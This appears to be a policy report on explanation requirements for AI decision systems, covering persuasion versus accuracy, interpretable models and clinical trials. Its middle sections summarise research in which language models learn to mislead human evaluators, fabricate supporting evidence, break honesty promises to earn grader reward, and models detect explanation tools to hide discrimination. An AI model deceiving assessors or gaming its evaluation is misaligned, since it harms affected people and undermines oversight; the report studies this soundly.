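On familiar subjects, people may need only ordinary knowledge to catch errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), people judging the fat content of food were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% without them. These figures cover both correct and incorrect recommendations, so they do not show that people caught more errors.

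### When would a requirement improve oversight?

In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do. An explanation requirement is therefore most likely to improve oversight under these conditions:

- The reviewer can tell whether the output is right, or at least whether the facts behind it are, at the time of the decision.
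- Checking the explanation takes much less time than deciding the case from scratch. The organisation can time both.
- The explanation leads to evidence that the AI did not write, and the reviewer can open that evidence without leaving the case.
- Wrong outputs usually leave a sign that the reviewer can see, such as a contradiction or a figure that does not match the file.
- The reviewer has the knowledge to recognise that sign, enough time to look for it, and the authority to overrule the system.
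- Reviewers gain something by catching errors, or at least do not suffer for working more slowly.
- The organisation plants known errors among real cases and counts how many its reviewers catch, as well as how many correct outputs they wrongly reject.

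## Would the requirement reward convincing systems over accurate ones?

An authority that plants known errors among real cases can find out whether explanations help people catch them. It would be easier to show assessors a sample of explanations and ask whether they find them satisfactory. The objection to this shortcut is that it could favour persuasive systems over accurate ones. The argument has four steps:

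1. Assessors can see how good an explanation seems, but usually not whether the decision is right.
2. How good it seems depends partly on whether the decision is right and partly on rhetoric, meaning anything that makes an account more convincing without improving the decision.
3. Developers improve whatever the authority scores.
4. They will therefore work on rhetoric wherever it raises the score more cheaply than accuracy does.

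### Two systems and a pass mark

Suppose two companies submit systems for approval, and the authority requires that at least 90% of each system's decisions convince its assessors.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions per 100 | 90 | 84 |
| Right decisions that convince assessors | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions that convince assessors | 40% | 95% |
| All decisions that convince assessors | 80.5% | 95% |
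| Errors accepted per 100 decisions | 4 | about 15 |

B passes and A fails, although A is more accurate and assessors catch most of its errors. However, assessors reject more of A's right decisions, 13.5 per 100 decisions compared with 4.2 for B. If rejecting a right decision is as bad as accepting a wrong one, assessors do only slightly better with A, making 17.5 mistakes per 100 decisions compared with 19.4 for B. A's advantage is much larger if accepting a wrong decision does more harm.

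The score is:

Score = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the system's accuracy, r is the share of right decisions that convince assessors, and w is the share of wrong ones that do. A's score is 0.90 × 85 + 0.10 × 40 = 80.5. Raising A's accuracy by one percentage point would add only 0.45 points to its score, while raising both r and w by one percentage point would add a full point. A could not pass by improving accuracy alone, because it would score only 85 even if all its decisions were right. Better accuracy would not raise B's score at all, because B's wrong decisions convince assessors as often as its right ones.

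The authority could instead score systems on the gap between r and w. A would then get 45 points and B none, which reverses the ranking. But the authority would have to know which decisions were right. It would also still need a minimum standard of accuracy, because a system that was right only half the time would beat A if its gap were 50 points.

The argument applies only if the authority judges explanations by how convincing they seem. An inspector who recalculates the lender's score from its formula, or reruns the model to check a counterfactual, will not be swayed by good writing. But these checks don't reward accuracy either. The argument applies most strongly to standards like the House of Lords committee's "full and satisfactory explanation", because someone has to decide whether an explanation satisfies them.

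### Can good arguments sell wrong answers?

The second step assumes that a persuasive explanation can make up for a wrong answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 participants and 11,780 observations. People rated how true a statement was on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers made some verdicts wrong on purpose and had the model argue for them.

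A wrong verdict without reasons raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72.

The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is weaker evidence that deception is inherently more persuasive, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and it measures only how far ratings moved. A rating of 4.5 for a true headline can rise by only half a point after an honest explanation but can fall by 3.5 after a deceptive one.

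People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation's reasons did not logically support its verdict than when they did, but there was no significant difference for true headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. An authority should therefore test its assessors' knowledge instead of asking them how much they know.

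Language models have become much more persuasive since GPT-3. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive on social and political issues.

The fourth step also depends on how hard it is to make a system persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. In one test, they trained a model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 percentage points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A developer could therefore make a system more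 convincing without making it much more capable.

The more persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But when one version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% with other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive replies made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

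Making false claims does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The persuasive models made more claims in each conversation, and more of those claims were wrong. A developer who wanted a high score might have no reason to make a system lie, but would have little reason to correct its mistakes unless the authority checked the claims. These experiments concerned political opinions, so they do not show how often people would accept a wrong decision about a loan or a diagnosis.

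### Training a model to win approval

More direct evidence for the third step comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether this training improves the answers or only the ratings.

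In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, who could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers had noticed that students usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval.

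| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, trained on the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of these cases. They learned to support wrong answers with better-chosen or invented evidence, though nobody told them to mislead people. Training also made their arguments more consistent. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

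After training, the model's programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that people wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find. This evaluator would have rewarded a developer for the worse program.

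Wen and colleagues then rewarded the models only for correct outputs. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled people far less often. But on the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A model trained to be correct could therefore fail a test that requires convincing explanations.

These results fit the argument fairly closely, because the evaluators in the reading task judged each answer together with the case for it. But the models were small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under strict time limits that an authority would not face.

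Later research suggests that models can also learn to pursue the approval of whoever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. They trained copies on invented documents about what the automated grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leaders wanted. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

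A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what the documents described as earning a high score.

If a system can recognise an assessment, it might give the authority better explanations during advance approval than it later gives the public. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. Their graders were automated, the tasks mostly involved code, and the versions of o3 they studied had received no safety training. An authority could check for this by comparing the explanations it saw during approval with a random sample from later use.

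### Choosing a flattering explanation

A company can also improve its score without changing its model, by choosing which explanation to show. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand the software's mistakes because both want a correct diagnosis, but a lender may prefer that a refused applicant not find grounds for a complaint.

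Many different explanations of a decision are defensible, so a lender could send whichever is least likely to cause trouble. It can choose the explanation tool, the tool's settings and the group of people with whom it compares the applicant. By changing the comparison group, the invented lender can change the main reason it gives for a refusal from income to the missed payment. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual.

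They also compared SHAP explanations from a breast cancer model that was right 96% of the time with explanations from the same kind of model trained on random labels. The second model had learned nothing useful about cancer, but the explanations were hard to tell apart. Assessors who saw only the explanations might not have been able to tell which model worked.

A company could use this freedom to hide discrimination. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents a method of searching for simple rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look considerably fairer. Suppose the lender's neural network decides 1,000 applications, and a set of rules about income and missed payments gives the same answer in 950. The other 50 applicants are women whom the network refused and the rules would have approved. The lender could publish the rules and accurately say that they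 match its system 95% of the time, even though all the discrimination is in the other 5%.

In a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such rules could also rationalise decisions about people whose cases had not been used to create them. Some could be transferred to other models, so the researchers expect the practice to be hard to detect. An inspector who checked the lender's rules against new applications might again find a close match.

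Other researchers have shown that explanations can hide discrimination. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but gave unbiased results when they detected the artificial cases that the explanation tools LIME and SHAP use, so the tools reported harmless reasons. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compared a company that runs a system remotely and explains its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason and gives them a different one. A person who receives only one explanation cannot prove that it is false.

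Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the system should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women. This is good advice for an authority looking for discrimination, but a rejected applicant usually cannot run the system.

This research relies on arguments, simulations and models built for the purpose, so it shows what a company could do but not how many companies do it. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, although they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting.

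### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

An authority can make rhetoric less rewarding by testing systems on cases whose answers it knows but its assessors do not. It might use old insurance claims that investigators later proved fraudulent, or scans from patients whose diagnosis a biopsy confirmed. It could then measure both the system's accuracy and how often assessors accept its errors, since accuracy alone would not show whether people could catch the remaining mistakes.

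Developers can train systems toward the same goal. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems, using a large model called the prover and a smaller one called the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
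3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats.

Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right, and the verifier would accept all its solutions and reject every wrong one. In the earlier example, the gap between right and wrong decisions would then be 100 points.

The training fell short of that ideal but made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors who had 45 seconds for each solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible.

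Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers that were rewarded only for convincing the verifier. They counted this attack on the verifier as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training, but no attack succeeded after the first round against verifiers a hundredth of its size. Rewarding persuasion alone can produce a system that is wrong most of the time, but a more capable and better-trained judge is harder to fool.

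The method needs problems with known answers, at least during training. Arithmetic has plenty of them, but a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Training a system on the loans the lender made might teach it to write checkable explanations for approvals without changing how it explains refusals.

### Letting another system argue back

Debate may help when the judge does not know the answer. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. This is meant to make it harder to win with a false argument, because each system can expose the other's errors. With an ordinary explanation, the system defends its own decision and nobody replies.

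*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in experiments with 507 people. The experiments used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. People who read a debate were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Those who questioned a single advocate, which sometimes argued for the true answer and sometimes for the false one, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

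Debate helped, but people had only two answers to choose from and could have scored about 50% by guessing. Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. An authority could use several assessors in the same way, but if they did no better than this, it would still approve many wrong answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with COVID-19 claims. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it slightly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, which is a reason for optimism. That tendency would favour the truth only when those beliefs were correct, and the experiment used subjective questions with no agreed answers.

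People judging a debate can still reward rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side exploited a bias, such as people's tendency to favour a longer argument. Most judges sided with that debater. Only two of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies did so, compared with 63% of the others. Eight judges are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that assessors should look for contradictions instead of asking which side sounds better.

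Replacing the human judge with an AI has had mixed results. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

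When AI judges err, they also tend to accept a wrong answer, which is the mistake that would let System B pass. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this mistake made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 test conditions, some of which used debate. An authority that relied on AI assessors would therefore need to count wrong approvals separately.

Debate may be more useful while developers are training a system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies before an AI judge scores the result. The researchers found that, compared with standard training on an AI judge's scores, this reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. This suggests that a critic can make it harder for a model to earn a high score through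 rhetoric, although the model can still fool the judge.

### Has a legal requirement had this effect?

None of these studies observed developers responding to an actual legal requirement by making systems more persuasive and less accurate. The training experiments show that rewarding approval can have this effect, and the work on hidden bias shows that companies would have the means. Neither measures how strongly developers would respond to a regulator's pass mark.

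Developers and their customers have other reasons to care about accuracy. A lender that bought System B would lose money whenever the system approved someone who later defaulted, however good the explanation was. But wrong refusals mostly harm applicants, and the lender may never discover the mistakes. A benefits office might even save money by wrongly refusing claims. Persuasive systems would have the greatest advantage where the people harmed by errors have no say in which system the organisation buys.

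A requirement could also push developers toward simpler models, as court rulings may have done with SCHUFA's credit score. It is harder to give a persuasive but inaccurate explanation of a simple formula than of a neural network that needs a separate program to explain it.

An authority could watch for the effect by testing every new version of a system, including those it rejects, on fresh cases with known answers. If explanation scores rose over several versions while accuracy stayed flat and assessors accepted more of the errors, developers would probably be making the explanations more persuasive, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If the authority kept only the explanation scores, the systems would appear to be improving.

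## How much accuracy is lost if only explainable systems may be used?

If an explanation requirement pushes developers toward simpler models, the accuracy lost is however much more accurate the excluded models would have been. The size of that loss depends on what the authority accepts as an explanation. A company can keep its most accurate model if a post-hoc explanation is enough, though that explanation may be wrong. If the authority accepts only interpretable models, the company may have to use a less accurate one. The House of Lords committee was willing to accept that loss in some safety-critical settings.

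### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns make sense to people, such as income and missed payments. She says complicated models often do no better than simple ones when such data is well prepared.

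Her best-known example is COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
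3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the best balance between errors and length. For example, a user can set it to add a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, the list's rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

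The short list also makes typing errors less likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Anyone can also see what is objectionable about the first rule, which uses age and sex to predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested.

The example is weaker evidence about machine learning than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts gain little from a secret model, but it doesn't show that a four-line model can match the best opaque one. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is a better test. The organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and her team won a prize with one.

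Rudin's theory is that this happens because a limited amount of data is not enough to identify one best model, so many different models will be almost equally accurate. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This is a good reason to look for an accurate interpretable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. That rule would not reduce measured accuracy, because it would not apply where the interpretable model performed worse. Her milder alternative would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

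### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like the invented lender's formula. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

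Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

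*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that the researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, but they did not know what else the networks might have learned, such as a similar pattern about pregnant women. So they chose logistic regression, because they could change its weight for asthma.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of interpretable model, a generalized additive model, to the records of 14,199 of the patients. This kind of model gives each input a curve instead of a single weight and adds up the results, so risk can rise slowly with age at first and steeply later. Theirs also included terms for ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two opaque models. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but an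 expert could delete or redraw the asthma curve.

The new model also linked chest pain to lower risk. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the 1990s network had learned this too, but nobody knew because the rule-writing program had not learned it. A hospital that used an interpretable model only to look for problems in an opaque one could miss some in the same way.

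Testing the network on past patients would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care. Correcting the problem might even have lowered the network's score. Comparing test accuracy therefore misses part of the value of an interpretable model. But someone still has to recognise a bad pattern. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, while a lender may have no comparable knowledge about which borrowers repay.

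### How large is the gap now?

Recent comparisons on tabular data range from no measurable accuracy gap to a substantial one. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

In medicine, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. The best opaque model's AUC was only 0.001 higher than the best explainable model's. Including two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, raised every model's AUC by about 0.05. Both may be results of the heart attack, so they are little use for finding undiagnosed cases.

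The gaps in credit scoring look larger. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) compared logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, using Taiwanese data on defaults and East African data on who had a bank account. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), an opaque model called TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 default datasets. But logistic regression is the industry's traditional method, and newer additive models might close some of the gap.

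Even an additive model can perform noticeably worse than an opaque one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900. The paper defends the opaque model by showing that a predictor built from its post-hoc explanations does almost as well, so the explanations lose little of the model's predictive information. This answers part of Rudin's objection, but explanations that are accurate overall can still be wrong about an individual applicant.

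| Task | Interpretable model | Opaque model | Opaque model's lead in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Additive, 0.858 | 0.849 | −0.008 |
| Past heart attack | Additive, 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.001 |
| Having a bank account, East Africa | Logistic regression, 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.019 |
| Credit default, Taiwan | Logistic regression, 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.056 |

Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table of past cases, they can make predictions without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 methods on 38 classification datasets from the benchmark *TabArena* (2025). For each method, the benchmark measures how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, as a percentage. The last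 column below applies the averages to an invented case in which the best method has an AUC of 0.920.

| Method | Average cut in error from switching to the best method | AUC in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, a tabular foundation model | 4.1% | 0.917 |
| CatBoost, which combines decision trees | 19.2% | 0.901 |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | 22.7% | 0.896 |
| Linear model | 33.1% | 0.880 |

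The additive model is close to CatBoost, as Rudin would expect, but well behind the best foundation model. So her claim no longer holds for tabular data in general, though it may still hold for a particular decision. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried two older foundation models on the heart data, and neither was meaningfully better than the additive model.

A company also has to try several interpretable methods before it concludes that none is good enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently the best for classification.

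The loss of accuracy also depends on how simple the model must be. A doctor could study the pneumonia model's 56 curves and heat maps in an afternoon, but a patient probably would not. If applicants had to be able to work out the decision by hand, often only a linear model or a short list of rules would qualify, and the table suggests that this would lose more accuracy.

Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise, in which an opaque program corrects the score from an interpretable logistic regression. It matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, but only 6.3% of borrowers got a result that came at least 90% from the regression. In the East African data, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a result that depended heavily on the opaque program. A lender using this method could therefore give its worst explanations to rural people, who have the least access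 to banks.

### Images, language and agents

Interpretability is much harder to define for images, as Rudin accepts, because a single pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a column in a loan table. She describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of the images it was trained on. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. The comparisons do determine the answer, but a neural network still computes how similar the parts are, and nobody can follow that calculation in full.

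Language models have no fully interpretable alternative. No model that a person could follow from start to finish can summarise a medical history or answer an unexpected question about benefits. Agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in many steps, have no such alternative either. A log can record every action an agent took, but not what in the model caused it to choose those actions.

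When no explainable system does the same task, the accuracy lost depends on what people would use instead. In Robbins's example of detecting cardiac arrests in emergency calls, the alternative is an operator working alone. Excluding the system would therefore lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, far more than any difference between models for loans.

Organisations can sometimes avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work. A lender could use a language model to find the income on an applicant's payslip, then use a formula to make the decision. A loan officer can check the income against the payslip without understanding the language model. This works only if the lender can list the relevant facts in advance.

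### From a gap to a number of errors

An accuracy gap is easy to convert into mistakes:

Extra errors = number of decisions × accuracy gap

A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more errors over 100,000 decisions. A gap in AUC can't be converted into errors this way, because AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and the number of errors also depends on the cut-off. At the cut-off in the heart study, the additive model and XGBoost each detected about 85% of the people who had had a heart attack and correctly cleared 67.9% of the others. Choosing the additive model, which is interpretable, would have caused almost no extra errors.

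An interpretable system can make up for lower accuracy if it lets people find and correct more errors. Suppose an opaque system is 90% accurate and an interpretable one 89%. Over 100,000 decisions, they make 10,000 and 11,000 errors. To make up the difference, people would have to correct 1,000 more errors with the interpretable system than with the opaque one, or about 9% of the interpretable system's errors. If it were only 85% accurate, they would have to correct 5,000 more, or a third of its 15,000 errors. They would also have to correct an additional error for every correct decision they wrongly overturned.

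Some repairs do not require an interpretable model. With a single cut-off, the additive model in the heart study detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nearly closed the gap by editing the model, but setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, including for XGBoost. The asthma pattern is better evidence for interpretability because ordinary testing would have missed it. Rudin reports a similar benefit in a project to predict electrical failures in New York. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly, while the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%.

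None of these studies measures how many errors an interpretable model lets people correct in daily use, so no one can say how often an organisation would reach 9%. The total number of errors also doesn't show who is harmed. A thousand errors spread across all patients may be less serious than a few hundred that send people with asthma home.

### Where would the requirement be cheap?

Requiring explainable systems loses little accuracy when a decision depends on a modest number of meaningful facts and an interpretable model has come close to the best opaque one on the same cases. This seems true of screening people from survey answers and predicting reoffending, and perhaps of many loan decisions. The main drawback is then the developer's time, since Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build.

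Allowing only explainable systems has a large downside when an opaque model is clearly more accurate and mistakes do serious harm. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed waivers for banks in this situation, which may become more common with tabular data as foundation models improve. It is also likely with medical scans, unless the authority accepts a network that points to similar images as interpretable enough.

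A strict explainability requirement amounts to a ban on agents and on systems for conversation and open-ended writing. An authority could avoid the ban by accepting a model's reasoning trace as its explanation, but these traces often omit what influenced the answer.

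## What other conditions could a system have to meet?

An authority could let organisations use an accurate system that nobody can explain, and protect people in other ways. It could require proof that the system works, monitor it after release, order audits, or guarantee everyone an appeal to a person. The debate about whether such conditions should replace explanations has gone on longest in medicine.

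### Trials before explanations

The simplest way to test outcomes is to run a system on past cases with known answers. A clinical trial is a stronger test. Doctors treat some patients with the system's help and others without it, and researchers compare how the patients fare.

London had already argued that testing matters more than explanation in medicine, and in 2021 two groups of researchers applied the idea to regulation. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in Science that regulators should not make explanations a condition of selling medical AI. They were criticising post-hoc explanations and did not object to interpretable models. In their view, a second program that imitates an opaque one gives doctors only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a quite different explanation. They wanted more clinical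 trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and more attention to how a device performs when its intended users operate it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also called in The Lancet Digital Health for "thorough and rigorous validation" across as many different populations as possible, to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not lose out (quoted in Holm 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*).

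Requiring trials would be a change. Babic and colleagues noted that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, usually without a trial. A regulator that dropped explanations without adding trials would have very little basis for judging a device.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between trials and explanations a "false dichotomy". They agree that thorough testing should be standard, but point out that trials are slow and expensive, often involve unrepresentative patients, and can quickly go out of date. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models, such as one that had learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia, before paying for a trial.

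Tests on past cases can also miss models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. A model might, for example, respond to a mark that radiographers tend to put on scans of very ill patients. If other hospitals use the same mark, the model will do well on their scans too. According to HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses*, researchers who found such shortcuts in imaging models warned that testing on outside data might not be enough to expose them.

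*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI highlighted the areas that had influenced it. The radiologists followed more of its correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. In Jabbour's study, highlighted X-rays did little to protect clinicians from biased models, so the benefit depends on the tool and the task. But the experiment measured how well doctors performed, which is what Babic and colleagues want regulators to do. A regulator could test a device with and without its explanations and approve whichever version leads to fewer harmful errors.

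Holm accepts that testing may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctors and patients are supposed to share. Suppose a well-tested but opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can say how accurate the system is, but not why it recommended this over a less drastic operation, so doctor and patient cannot properly weigh the recommendation together. Trial results for each operation would give the patient much of the information they need, although they would not show why the system recommended this one for this patient.

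Babic and colleagues make an exception for a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and uses a system to decide who gets one. In that case, they would prefer an interpretable model with criteria fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate, because they think a fair procedure justifies the lost accuracy.

Outside medicine, it may never become clear whether a decision was right. A lender, for example, can't see whether someone it refused would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it wants to exclude anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying. It lends to 400 people chosen at random from 10,000 refusals, and 340 of them repay. That is 85%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the lender is turning away many people it wants as customers. To learn this, it has to accept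 losses on the 60 loans that aren't repaid. A benefits office could do something similar by fully investigating a random sample of claims, including ones its system classifies as honest.

### Self-driving vehicles

Governments are preparing to approve self-driving vehicles based on demonstrated safety. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation launched in June, contains ten draft principles for judging this. It sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of an average driver. The consultation closed in September, and the government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

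The department considered a principle on explainability but left it out, saying that the subject was "best dealt with elsewhere". It included one on predictability, which requires a vehicle to behave in ways that other road users understand. That choice makes sense, because a pedestrian at a crossing needs to know what the car will do next and has no time for an explanation.

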